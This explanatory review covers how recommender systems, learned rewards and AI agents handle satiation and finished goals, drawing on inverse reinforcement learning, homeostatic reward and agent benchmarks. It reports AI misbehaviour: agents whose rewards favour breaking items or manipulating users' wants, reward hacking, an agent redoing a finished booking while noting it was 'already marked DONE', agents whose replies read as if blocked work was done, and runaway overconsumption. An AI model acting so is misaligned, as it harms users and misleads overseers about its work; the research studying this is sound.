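If the reward in these models is enjoyment, better spacing benefits both the listener and the service. But companies often optimise for engagement, such as clicks and time spent. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) notes that engagement may or may not produce value for the people involved, and that many recommenders therefore also use other signals.

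Timing can make the difference larger because satiation is one reason people stop watching. Suppose successive videos on one topic give rewards of 3, 1.5 and 0.75, and the viewer stops when the next reward would be below 1, so they watch two. If the service alternates between two such topics, each recovers enough while the other plays that the reward never falls below 2, and the viewer never stops. The viewer is better off if the reward measures how much good the videos do them. But if it measures only how tempting the next video is, alternating may keep them watching when they would be better off going to bed.

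A summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a model in which content differs in its value to the user and in its "moreishness", or how strongly it makes them want more. Users can consume a lot of moreish content while benefiting little from it, and a platform may mistake this overconsumption for enjoyment.

Saig and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, argue that the interests of users and platforms can coincide. They treat interest as a limited resource that use depletes and rest restores. Good recommendations make people visit more often, but frequent visits wear down their interest until they visit less. The system can answer some visits by suggesting a break instead of showing an item. In the long run, the number of visits settles at

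visits = m/(1 − p) × (1 − d/(1 − p))

where p is the share of visits that the system answers with a break. The number m is higher when interest recovers quickly compared with how fast use depletes it, and d is lower when the recommendations are more attractive. Breaks increase visits only if d is below 0.5, and the best share is then 1 − 2d. The model therefore recommends breaks for the users whom the recommendations attract most.

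Suppose m is 8 visits a day and d is 0.25. Without breaks, the user makes 6 visits and sees 6 items. The best policy is to suggest a break on half of all visits, which raises visits to 8 but reduces the items seen to 4. The user's interest, on a scale from 0 to 1, rises from 0.25 to 0.5. This user could well be better off, seeing fewer things and caring more about each. But they also check the service more often, which someone trying to cut down might not want.

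Saig and Rosenfeld tested the method with film ratings from the website MovieLens and simulated visits. It raised visits by 5.98% compared with never suggesting a break, and by 5.74% compared with a simple rule that suggested a break whenever use passed a limit, even though they chose the best limit after seeing the results. The simple rule therefore gained almost nothing, and with a slightly lower limit it did harm. They assume that long-term engagement and well-being are closely connected but did not measure well-being, so the simulation shows a possible gain for the platform but not for the user.

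In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) try to separate usefulness from engagement by modelling when people visit. This could help where likes and viewing time are misleading, since someone who regrets an evening of scrolling may be slower to come back.

But return visits are hard to interpret for the same reasons as repeat purchases. A listener may stay away because the service has already given them all the music they wanted that week. Someone who finds a flat through a property website has no reason to return after moving in, so a system that measured usefulness by return visits would count that success as a failure. To distinguish this person from one who left because the site was useless, the system would need data on whether they had found a flat.

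## How can a learned reward represent a goal that has been reached?

A property website that knew which users had found a flat would still need a way to act on that fact. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a reward, a number that measures how good each step was, and learns to choose the actions that bring the highest total reward. Whether the agent stops once a goal is met depends on what it is rewarded for.

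Suppose an agent watches a person who has no kettle. On the first of ten days, the person orders one at a cost of 2, and it arrives at once. At least two rewards could explain the order. An ordering reward gives the person 3 every time they order a kettle, while an owning reward gives them 1 for each day they have at least one kettle.

| Plan for the ten days | Total under the ordering reward | Total under the owning reward |
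|---|---|---|
| Never order | 0 | 0 |
| Order once, on day one | 1 | 8 |
| Order every day | 10 | −10 |

Both rewards explain the order on day one. If the agent takes over the shopping on day two, it buys nine more kettles under the ordering reward but none under the owning reward, where a second kettle costs 2 and adds nothing.

### Why one order fits both rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour. Ng and Russell showed in 2000 that this problem is ill-posed, as Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) note in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*. Here, "ill-posed" means that the same behaviour can fit more than one reward.

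To compare possible rewards, researchers usually assume that people choose better actions more often, but not always. For two actions, such as ordering a kettle and waiting, the usual formula is the Bradley-Terry rule from the first section. An action's score is the total reward the person can expect if they take it and then choose as well as possible. On day one, the ordering reward makes ordering worth 1 more than waiting, since the person gains 3 and pays 2. The owning reward also makes it worth 1 more, because ordering today gives a total of 8 and ordering tomorrow gives 7. Under either reward, the probability of an order is therefore 73%, so observing one doesn't help tell the two rewards apart.

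The following days do separate the two rewards. Under the ordering reward, the chance of an order is still 73% on day two, but under the owning reward it falls to 12%. A day without an order is therefore 3.3 times as likely under the owning reward, and three such days in a row are 35 times as likely. This assumes the person could have ordered on those days. If they were away or had no money left, the missing orders are weak evidence of what they want.

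A third reward, which gives 3 for the person's first order and nothing for any later one, also predicts no more orders. The agent can tell it apart from the owning reward by seeing what the person does when the kettle breaks or the parcel goes missing. Only the owning reward predicts another order, provided enough days are left to justify the price. An agent that learned the first-order reward would leave the person without a kettle, which is false retirement. Seeing someone receive a kettle as a present would also help, because only the owning reward predicts that they won't then order one.

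### Putting the need into the state

Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the reward depends only on the current state and action, and that this relationship doesn't change. A reward for owning a kettle fits this assumption as long as the state includes whether the person has one.

If the state records only that the person is on the shop's website, all ten days look the same. The person ordered on one of them, so the best-fitting reward makes ordering worth 2.2 less than waiting, which gives a 10% chance of ordering each day. An agent that always picks the action with the higher reward will never order a kettle, even for someone who has none. If the agent instead copies the person's frequencies, it will order a kettle every ten days on average, even for someone who has several. Leaving out whether the person already has a kettle can therefore cause either false retirement or false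 continuation.

A learned reward can represent a goal that has been reached if the state includes the need. For a kettle, the state has to record whether a working one is in the house, and for detergent, how much is left. For a song, it could include the satiation level from Baucells and Sarin's model. Rust's model of bus engines already works this way, using mileage as the state. As with shops' recommenders, the data are hard to get.

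*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) adds a different kind of stock to the state, a running total of the rewards the agent has received. This lets an agent aim for a particular total instead of the highest one. For example, an agent that should buy three boxes of detergent could start with a stock of −3, add 1 for each box, and aim to finish at zero. A fourth box would take it past the target. In the video game Pong, a single trained agent could reach different target scores within a range, depending on its starting stock.

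### Letting the reward depend on history

The reward can also depend on what has happened so far. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) does this with a reward machine, a small set of memory states and rules for moving between them. In its example, a robot delivers coffee to an office. The machine starts in a state where reaching the office earns nothing. When the robot picks up the coffee, the machine moves to a state where reaching the office earns a reward of 1. Delivery then moves the machine to a final state, after which there is no more reward.

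The reward for entering the office depends on history, because it is 1 with coffee and 0 without. Once the situation includes the machine's state, the reward depends only on the present. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes a reward machine as keeping enough memory to turn a history-dependent reward back into an ordinary one. The two repairs are therefore closely related, and reward machines mainly help when the reward depends on a sequence of events rather than on something the agent can observe directly.

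A machine for the kettle needs two states, "no kettle" and "has kettle". The kettle's arrival moves it to "has kettle", and a breakage moves it back. The timing of the reward also matters. If the machine gives 3 on each arrival and nothing for a breakage, an agent that can break the kettle gains 1 each time it does so and orders a replacement. Giving 1 for each day in "has kettle" removes this incentive.

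A reward machine has a fixed number of states, so it can count only up to a limit. Tracking up to three boxes of detergent, for example, takes four states. The machine also depends on the agent detecting the relevant events. If the agent never learns that the kettle broke, the machine stays in "has kettle" and the person gets no replacement.

Toro Icarte and colleagues say that reward machines can be learned from demonstrations, and *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) combines reward machines with inverse reinforcement learning. But the demonstrations have to include the relevant events. For example, an agent that has only seen people buy kettles has no evidence of what they do when a kettle breaks.

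### What thirsty mice seem to want

Several research groups have tested rewards that change over time on the same recordings of mice in a maze. Ten mice on restricted water moved freely for seven hours in the dark through a labyrinth of 127 junctions and end points, with a water port at one end point. Another ten mice had no water restriction and no port.

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, describe the reward at each place s and time t as a weighted sum of a few maps:

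reward(s, t) = Σ weight(k, t) × map(k, s)

Each map k gives a fixed reward for every place in the maze, and the maps' weights change gradually over time. The researchers didn't specify the maps in advance. From 200 similar trips by the thirsty mice, the method recovered one map with a high reward at the water port and another with a high reward at the entrance, where the mice lived. The water map had a high weight at the start of a trip, and the home map had the higher weight after about six seconds. For the mice with unrestricted water, the method found a home map and a map that rewarded exploring. On trips not used for fitting, it made much better predictions than methods with a fixed reward.

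The shift from water to home looks like the result of a fulfilled goal, and Ashwood and colleagues attribute it to satiation and fatigue. But the weights depend on the number of seconds since the trip began, not on how much the mouse has drunk. The method would predict the same turn towards home for a mouse that found the port blocked. The port also gave water at most once every 90 seconds, so even a mouse that was still thirsty had reason to leave after drinking. Giving the mice drinks of random size would be a better test, because if satiation matters, a mouse should stay away from the port longer after a larger drink.

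Ashwood and colleagues say that the method also needs data from more than a hundred trips, and that a single decision may reveal nothing about which goal is active. A shop often has only one kettle purchase to learn from.

Later studies replaced the gradual weights with switches between separate goals. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) describes the thirsty mice as switching between "thirsty" and "tired", with a higher probability of going from thirsty to tired than back. But the switching probability depends only on the current goal. If the chance of leaving "thirsty" is 10% per step, it is 10% whether the mouse has just drunk its fill or has drunk nothing. Sheng and colleagues point out that such a model can't capture switches caused by accumulated experience, such as satiation.

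In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) let the switches between rewards depend on where the mouse is, and the reward depend on where it has just been. When the mice were exploring, arriving at the water port had an estimated reward of 0.7. For a mouse already there, leaving had a reward of 1.0 and staying had only 0.4. A reward based only on the current location could not assign a higher value to arriving than to staying. Ke and colleagues explain this result by the 90-second limit, which again makes it weak evidence of satiation. On a second set of recordings, of mice in an empty arena, adding history to the reward made the predictions worse, possibly because of how the researchers had prepared the data.

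Remembering more steps quickly increases the computation needed, because two locations in this maze already give 16,129 combinations. Sheng and colleagues instead train a small neural network to summarise the history. They first tested it on a simulated agent whose probability of abandoning its goal rose with each barrier it hit, from 15% after one barrier to 30% after two and so on up to 90%. The network tracked this hidden count. The older model with memoryless switches predicted the agent's actions almost as well but was worse at recovering what the agent valued after giving up. Good predictions are therefore limited evidence that a method has found the right reward.

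On the mouse recordings, the network had a log-likelihood of −0.65 on trips it hadn't seen, compared with −0.73 for the method of Ke and colleagues (higher is better). None of these comparisons includes a direct measure of thirst, so they show that the mice's apparent goals change but not why.

### Reward as progress towards a set point

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from the need itself. Their model gives each bodily need an ideal level, called a set point, and defines drive as the distance from it:

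drive = (Σ |set point − level|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The sum is over all the needs, and n and m control the shape of the curve. The reward for an action is the drive before it minus the drive after it.

Suppose an animal needs only water, and its water level is 2 with a set point of 5. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is the squared distance between the level and the set point, so it starts at 9. Each drink raises the level by 1.

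| Drink | Level afterwards | Drive afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Second | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Third | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Fourth | 6 | 1 | −1 |

The reward for drinking shrinks as the animal approaches the set point, then turns negative once the animal passes it. If the animal loses water, drinking becomes rewarding again, so the same formula also represents a want that returns after being satisfied.

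The set point for kettles could be one. Getting the first kettle then gives a reward of 1, and getting a second gives −1. Breaking the only kettle gives −1 and replacing it gives 1, so an agent gains nothing by doing both.

If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the intermediate levels cancel and the total depends only on the starting and final levels, so an animal that stays thirsty all day and drinks in the evening gets the same total as one that drinks in the morning. Keramati and Gutkin therefore give later rewards less weight. They prove that maximising the total reward is then equivalent to minimising the total distance from the set point over time, with later distances also counting less.

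Another simulation covered an older experiment in which thirsty animals had learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water instead. Animals that received the water by mouth pecked the yellow key more at first, then less. Animals that received it directly into the stomach never learned to peck the yellow key. The simulation reproduced both results by assuming that animals use what they sense in the mouth to judge how much a drink will relieve their thirst.

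In the group that drank by mouth, pecking eventually fell at both keys. It fell at the green key because that key no longer gave water, and at the yellow key, which still did, because the animals had had enough. Two such declines could look alike in a record of pecks, but only the yellow key would help when the animal is thirsty again.

The reward also depends on an estimate of what an action will achieve, which can be wrong. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals like saccharin because its sweetness makes them overestimate how well it will meet their need for food. Similarly, an agent that treats an order confirmation as proof that a person has a kettle will record the goal as met even if the parcel is lost.

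Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues used this reward to train agents with four needs in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022). Halfway through training, they fixed one need at 20, far above its set point of 5. That need then contributed no reward, because its distance from the set point could no longer change. An agent with a separate network for each need continued to manage the other three, but an agent with a single network did much worse.

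The researchers chose the set points in these simulations. An assistant would have to learn them for each person, and it can't tell from one purchase, such as Rayner's toilet seat, whether the buyer is a collector.

### An assistant that is unsure of the goal

Assistance games include uncertainty about the person's goal. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) defines an assistance game as one in which a person and an assistant share a reward that only the person knows at the start. The assistant has to infer the goal from what the person does.

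Suppose the assistant thinks it equally likely that the person wants one kettle or collects them. A second kettle is worth a net 1 to a collector and −2 to someone who only wanted one. By the threshold rule in the first section, the assistant should buy the second kettle only if the probability that the person is a collector is above two-thirds, so it should wait. If it instead asks, and buys only when the person says yes, the expected value is 0.5, so asking is worthwhile if the interruption reduces that value by less than 0.5.

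The assistant can also learn by watching whether the person orders more kettles. If a collector behaves as the ordering reward predicts, a day without an order raises the probability that the person wanted only one kettle from 50% to 77%, and three such days raise it to 97%. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what an action reveals depends on the person's whole way of acting. If the person expects the assistant to do the ordering, three days without an order are not evidence that they have enough kettles.

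Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game in a version of Minecraft, where an assistant helps a person build a particular house without seeing the plan. The reward is the reduction in the number of block changes still needed, so a correct change gives 1 and an incorrect one gives −1. When that number reaches zero, there is no more reward to gain, as with homeostatic reward. Any further change would make the house worse, so the best action is to leave it alone.

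A simulated person working alone completed 71% of the house on average and took 200 actions, each placing or breaking a block. With the trained assistant, the person took 158 actions and the two completed 80% of the house, with the assistant building 27% of the house. The assistant also reduced the work for real players. It sometimes built the walls too high, but when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it inferred that the walls had already reached the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

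An assistant trained with a standard method did much worse in the same game. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong and earned a negative reward, so it learned to build almost nothing. It avoided false continuation but left the player with an unfinished house. The results for the better assistant don't show how it behaves after a house is complete, since on average a fifth of the house was still missing.

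In this game, the goal stays the same until the end. A fixed goal can still account for a person who stops wanting a kettle after buying one, because the state can record whether they own a kettle. But if a player decides halfway through building a house to build a shed instead, the assistant may treat the new blocks as mistakes in building the house.

### When the reward itself changes

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person whose values can change during the interaction, including as a result of the AI's actions. In one example, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, but later asks it to ignore that and order fast food, so the assistant has to decide which request to follow.

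They compare eight possible objectives and find weaknesses in all of them. These four show the main difficulties:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can keep serving an old want |
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Can make it worthwhile to change the person's wants |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores objections they had earlier |
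| ParetoUD | Every version of the person, each of whom must do at least as well as with no AI action | May allow only inaction |

An assistant that uses a listener's initial reward can keep playing a song after the listener's enjoyment has faded. Suppose it learns that the listener values a song at 3 and then plays it four times. The plays are worth 12 under the initial reward, but the listener's actual enjoyment would total only 5.6 if the song gets duller with each play, as in the earlier example. Carroll and colleagues suggest that learning a reward model once and then optimising it may amount to using the initial reward. Learning it again later might not be enough if the system has meanwhile influenced the person to keep wanting the same thing.

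Real-time reward would account for the listener's boredom, but it can encourage an assistant to create new wants. For example, the assistant could persuade someone that their working kettle looks shabby, then earn a reward for replacing it. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who at first objects to seeing conspiracy theories but comes to like them. The first exposure scores −100 and each later one scores 100, so over three or more steps the objective favours turning him into a conspiracy theorist.

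Adding a person's state of mind to the state doesn't settle which of their evaluations should count. This hardly matters with a kettle, because the person would probably agree both before and after buying one that a second isn't useful. A listener who is sick of a song might also agree with their earlier self that the service should play it only when they would enjoy it. In these cases, recording what has changed is enough. But Alice's two requests conflict even if the assistant has a complete record of her state of mind, so it also needs a rule for choosing between them.

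### What enters the score of a language model's answer

Reward models for language models usually have a much simpler input, a prompt and a response, so what the user already has can affect the score only if the prompt mentions it. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) trained such models on data in which each prompt was the beginning of a conversation.

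The annotator who picks the better of two responses is often not the user. Their label records which response they thought was better for the prompt they saw, not whether either response met the user's need.

Wang and colleagues do build a form of diminishing returns into the reward, by changing the score to

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x))

The original score of response y to prompt x is r(x, y), and r_ref is the score of a reference response that is already good enough. The function σ converts the difference, r(x, y) − r_ref, into the probability that people would prefer the new response to the reference. When models were trained to be helpful, r_ref was set at a score that 85% of sampled responses fell below.

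| Score minus reference | Changed score | Gain from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2.13 | |
| 0 | −0.69 | 1.43 |
| 2 | −0.13 | 0.57 |
| 4 | −0.02 | 0.11 |

The original score rises by the same amount from each row to the next, but the changed score rises by less each time. Suppose people would prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. In the basic version of the method, training on the original scores raises the probability of the better response relative to the other by a factor of 10. With the changed scores, the factor is only 1.01. Training therefore favors improving poor answers over perfecting good ones. It also makes reward hacking, the exploitation of errors in the reward model, less likely at very high scores.

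But these diminishing returns apply to the quality of one answer, while satiation depends on what the user has already had. If the prompt doesn't mention an earlier answer or purchase, a response gets the same changed score the first time and the tenth. The change never reverses the order of two responses to the same prompt. If a reward model scores advice about kettles above advice about toasters for someone who already has a kettle, it will still do so after the change.

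Even if each user has a separate reward model, the score needs to depend on what she owns and when she bought it. A model that stayed the same over time could learn that Rayner likes plain white toilet seats, but it would score a recommendation for one just as highly after she bought it as before. The training data also need comparisons both from people who have bought the item and from people who haven't. Without a record of who owns what, the model would average over the two groups, as in the first section's example of a shopper choosing between a kettle and a toaster.

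## What makes an AI agent stop once a task is done?

An AI agent carries out tasks for someone by taking actions, such as placing an order or sending an email. It needs a way to score possible next actions and a rule for when to stop working on a task. The classical rule comes from *Intention is choice with commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990), in which a rational agent keeps a goal until it believes that it has achieved the goal, that the goal is impossible, or that the reason for adopting it no longer holds.

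Suppose someone asks an agent to get a kettle for a flat they are about to rent. If a shop cancels the order, the agent tries another shop. It stops when it believes the person has a kettle, when it believes no shop will deliver one, or when it learns that the person isn't taking the flat.

*Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007) restates the formal definitions. An agent has an achievement goal, p, if it has chosen that p will be true later and believes that p is false now. The goal is persistent if the agent won't give it up before it believes either that p is true or that p will never be true. These conditions concern the agent's beliefs, so a mistaken belief can cause either of the errors in the first section. If a kettle arrives and nobody tells the agent, it will buy another. If it misreads a message and believes that a toaster has been delivered,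 it will stop too soon.

*Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* describes GOAL, a programming language whose agents, by default, drop a goal only when they believe they have achieved it. Such an agent would keep trying to buy a discontinued kettle unless its programmer added a rule for giving up.

The condition about reasons is the least developed of the three. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) points out that Cohen and Levesque don't analyse the "other reasons" for which an agent might abandon a goal. People often stick with a goal long after another has become the better choice. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) repeated an experiment on this tendency with language models and found that GPT-5 persisted even longer than people did.

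### Goals that end and goals that don't

Cohen and Levesque's rule covers only achievement goals, which are finished once the agent reaches a certain state. Goldman and Lang (1993), in *Intentions in Time*, object that the rule doesn't let an agent aim for a future state if that state already holds. Under the rule, the owner of a baseball club that has just won the pennant couldn't intend to win it again next year. Similarly, an agent working for a household with a full box of detergent couldn't aim for the household to have detergent next month.

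A maintenance goal is a goal of keeping a state true over time. The agent keeps the goal after reaching the state, though it has nothing to do for now. Suppose a household uses a box of detergent every 30 days and delivery takes three days. An agent that adopts the goal "have detergent" only when the box is empty leaves the household without any for three days each time. An agent with a maintenance goal can order a new box when three days' worth is left. In GOAL, an agent can't adopt a goal that it believes it has already achieved, so the programmer would have to define the goal as having more than three days' supply and add a rule that adopts it again whenever the supply runs low.

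With a kettle, the two kinds of goal lead to different behavior only once it breaks, when an agent with the maintenance goal buys a replacement. The reward for owning in the last section and Keramati and Gutkin's reward for approaching a set point both describe maintenance goals.

Another objection, which Creel and colleagues credit to Singh, is that Cohen and Levesque's agent can't intend to do the same thing twice in a row. Once it has ordered a kettle, "having just ordered a kettle" is already true, so it can't be a goal. Creel and colleagues solve this by tying each action to its intended outcome. A lumberjack who swings an axe twice intends a deeper cut the second time. By the same reasoning, ordering a second kettle is a new goal if it is for the office, but repeats a finished one if it is for the same kitchen. To tell these cases apart, an agent has to record the purpose of each order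 as well as the item.

### Detecting that a task is finished

The classical rule takes the agent's beliefs as given, but an assistant that manages a to-do list often has to guess whether someone has done a task, because people forget to tick things off. In *Task Completion Detection*, White, Hassan Awadallah and Sim (2019), working at Microsoft, used logs from a popular digital assistant to train models to detect finished tasks from clues such as the task's wording, its age and the user's history. The models were right more than 80% of the time.

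That accuracy could prevent many unnecessary reminders, but deleting tasks based on it would be risky. Suppose a list has 50 finished tasks and 50 open ones, and a detector classifies 80% of each correctly. The assistant would remind the user about 10 tasks they had done and drop 10 they hadn't. If forgetting a task is nine times as bad for the user as getting an unnecessary reminder, then under the threshold rule from the first section, the assistant should keep reminding them unless the estimated probability that the task is done is at least 90%.

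Language models usually have no separate list of goals to tick off. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) studied how one model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, keeps track of what it is doing while it writes a program with two to four listed parts. They found 122 attention heads (components that bring information from earlier text to the current position) whose output indicates which part comes next. Using the output from three tokens (short pieces of text) before the code for a part began, they could produce a correct description of that part more than 90% of the time. The signal persisted while the model wrote the part and faded towards the end.

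The model can't carry such a signal forward unchanged through a long stretch of text, because each step from one token to a later one uses up some of its limited layers. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that it instead keeps rereading the task, compares it with the progress visible so far, and does what remains. To test this, they changed what the attention heads read from the task description while the model was partway through one part of the program, and the model switched to writing another part. The evidence comes from short coding tasks. If agents work this way more generally, stopping depends on the text showing that the work is done and on the model connecting that with the latest request.

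### When a user mentions a finished step again

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) tests whether agents make this connection. In each test, a simulated user gives the agent a plan for a company purchase, with steps such as asking for quotes and selecting a vendor. Over 44 messages, the user asks for steps out of order, cancels one and changes which steps depend on others. The agent should carry out each step once when the user asks for it, refuse steps that are blocked or cancelled, and repeat a finished step only when the user explicitly orders a repeat.

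Two of the messages mention a finished step again without asking the agent to repeat it. In one project, the agent obtained an insurance certificate at message 15. At message 20, the user brought up the insurance again with a new work-order number. The agent should have confirmed that the certificate was done. When it had only the conversation, it booked the work a second time. It did the same when it had an accurate checklist, and wrote that the step was "already marked DONE in the checklist, but we proceed".

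The researchers compared four ways of giving the agent the record of the project:

- **Conversation only:** The agent has the original plan and the messages so far.
- **Checklist:** An accurate list of each step's status appears with every message.
- **Instruction:** Separate software works out which step the user means and adds a line such as "already done" or "eligible, execute now".
- **Instruction and block:** The software also refuses any booking for a step that is blocked, cancelled or already done, unless the user has ordered a repeat.

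For the last two, a language model builds the record from the user's plan, and the software marks a step as done only when it has a valid receipt. The table gives the share of ten-step projects that the agent completed without a mistake. Each figure comes from 128 projects.

| Record given to the agent | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
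| Checklist | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Instruction | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Instruction and block | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

This strict measure makes small error rates look large. If mistakes were independent and equally likely at every message, a success rate of 0.38 over 44 messages would mean the agent handled 97.8% of messages correctly. But the measure is reasonable for this kind of work, because one mistake can make a company pay for the same insurance twice, even if the agent handles the other 43 messages correctly. Repeating finished steps was the most common failure when the agent had only the conversation to work from.

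The 0.98 in the last row is weak evidence about the agent. A program that tried to book every request without remembering anything would score 0.99 behind the same block, which would stop nearly all of its mistakes. For Qwen3-235B, the advantage of blocking over instructions alone also depends on how replies are scored. A reply that quotes a booking code while refusing to do the work counts as a booking. When the researchers counted such replies as refusals, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The larger effect is the increase from 0.55 to 0.84, where the agent could have ignored the instruction but usually followed it.

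Agents also did better with a record they kept themselves. When its plan included an instruction to keep its own list of finished steps, Qwen3-235B succeeded on 70% of the ten-step projects, compared with 55% with the accurate checklist, even though nobody checked its list. Zhang, Kweon and Han suggest that writing down a step's status affects behaviour more than reading it does. The agent still repeated finished steps 21 to 27 times per 128 projects.

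Letting the model reason before each reply more than doubled its success rate when it had only the conversation to work from. With reasoning, the checklist no longer helped on ten-step projects, but it still helped on harder projects with fifteen steps and more dependencies, where the four success rates were 0.63, 0.88, 0.95 and 0.93.

The effect of reasoning depends on whether the plan includes a rule that the agent should perform each step only once. With reasoning, the stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, completed 16 of 32 projects without the rule and all 32 with it. Without reasoning, the rule raised its successes only from 4 to 11. When the rule is missing, models tend to treat another request for a finished step as a new order.

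A user who mentions a finished task may sometimes want it repeated. For example, a person who mentions insurance with a new work-order number might want a second certificate. By majority vote, three language-model raters judged 90 of 94 such messages to be mentions of finished work rather than orders to repeat it. This gives some support for the scoring, but the raters weren't people, and a real agent could ask the user what they meant.

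### When the record or the match is wrong

A stronger record makes the agent depend more on the record's accuracy. Zhang, Kweon and Han tested this by adding errors to the record behind the block, marking unfinished steps as done and deleting dependencies. Success fell from 0.98 to 0.72 with an average of about 0.8 errors per project, to 0.41 with 1.9 errors, and to 0.06 with 6.5. A single step wrongly marked as done ruined a project wherever it occurred, because the software then blocked the agent from doing work the user still needed.

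Errors in matching requests to steps did similar harm. In the main tests, the user's messages followed fixed templates, and the software nearly always identified the right step. When another language model reworded the messages, the software matched about 97.7% of them correctly, which left about one wrong match in a 44-message project. Success fell from 0.92 to 0.58 with instructions and from 1.00 to 0.78 with the block. It didn't change significantly with the conversation or the checklist, which don't use the matching software.

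Because of a wrong match, a request for an open step can return a confident message that the step is already done. An agent that obeys the message leaves the work undone, an error called false retirement. Better models follow instructions not to act more often, so they are also more likely to be misled by wrong ones. On the harder projects, Qwen3.6-35B followed 85% of these instructions, Qwen3-235B followed 95% and DeepSeek V4 Pro followed all of them.

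The block can also mislead the user. In 70 of the 86 cases where the block refused a booking by Qwen3.6-35B, the agent's reply still read as though the work had been done. Telling the agent about the refusal before it replied eliminated the problem. Blocking also can't make an agent take a step. Of the 68 steps that Qwen3-235B missed while the block was in place, the record wrongly listed 35 as blocked, the agent declined to do 17 despite being told to, and the other 16 had the wrong code or work-order number.

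The results on two outside benchmarks fit this pattern. In an airline customer-service test, many of Qwen3-235B's failures were changes that the airline's rules forbid. Software can check for these changes, and blocking them raised the model's success rate from 0.39 to 0.54. In PM-Bench, a test of remembering to act when a cue appears in ordinary text, the software had to infer whether an action was due. Showing the record to Qwen3-235B worked best, scoring 0.77 compared with 0.70 to 0.72 for the two stronger methods. For Qwen3.6-35B, blocking every action the software classified as not due lowered the score to 0.55, from 0.63 with the conversation alone. The software blocked about 22 actions per run, and 17 of them were due.

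The main experiment covers steps that stay finished unless the user orders a repeat, so they are all achievement goals. For a goal such as buying detergent, the "done" status would have to expire, and Zhang, Kweon and Han did not study expiry. Their users were also scripted and always cooperative.

### Holding a quantity at a target

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025; revised February 2026) tested maintenance goals directly by having GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, two small models from 2024, manage simple quantities over 100 steps. At each step, the model received the current levels, its rewards and the full history, and replied with how much to consume or harvest. Each model did ten trials of each of the four tasks.

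In the first homeostasis task, the model had to keep one level near a target while random changes pushed it up or down. Consumption raised the level and earned a reward equal to the amount consumed. If the level was more than 10 units above or below the target, the model received a penalty of 10 for each unit of distance from the target. The second homeostasis task had two such levels. In another task, the model had to build up two totals with diminishing returns, and in the last, it had to harvest a crop that grows back.

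Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't report failure rates, but a summary published with the code, levitation-opensource's *BioBlue*, gives an overall verdict on each set of ten trials:

| Task | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Keep one level near a target | Generally succeeded | Generally succeeded |
| Keep two levels near their targets | Failed, sometimes extremely | Failed |
| Balance two totals with diminishing returns | Failed | Failed without a hint, mostly succeeded with one |
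| Harvest a crop that grows back | Partly failed | Partly failed |

The verdicts don't establish how many of the ten trials went wrong, but some went well throughout. The paper's detailed examples are selected failures, so they show how a run can go wrong but not how often.

Many failures began after a good start. In one trial with two levels, GPT-4o mini managed both for about 40 steps, then kept consuming for the second until that level was more than 200 units above its target. In another trial, it began overconsuming for one level at step 8 and later raised the amount by 5 at almost every step, from 15 at step 31 to 325 at step 99. By then that level was 10,984 units above its target, and the model received a reward of 325 for consuming and a penalty of about 110,000 for the excess. It kept the other level within 10 units of its target in nearly all the steps the paper shows.

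The diminishing-returns task shows how an agent can continue after reaching a goal. The totals started at 110 and 120, and the model could add 10 units per step. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku sensibly shifted its harvest, little by little, towards the smaller total, and by step 7 the totals were nearly equal at 149 and 151. It then kept shifting until it was putting all 10 units into the first total, which reached 1,076 while the second stayed at 154.

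In this task, the reward for a total is proportional to the logarithm of its size, so an extra unit at the end of that trial would have been worth about seven times as much added to the smaller total as to the larger. By Gossen's second law, the model should have kept the two totals about equal. If it had split the 1,000 units to finish with 615 in each, it would have earned 337 in harvest rewards instead of 254 and avoided most of a separate penalty for imbalance.

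### Runaway maximising or repetition?

Pihlakas and Kuriakose say the failures resemble a "runaway optimiser", a system that pursues one quantity without limit and ignores everything else. They use the term to describe the behaviour and list several possible causes. Models may default to maximising under uncertainty, or training may lead them to add up different objectives without accounting for diminishing returns. If every unit were equally valuable, putting ten units into one objective would be as good as splitting them between objectives.

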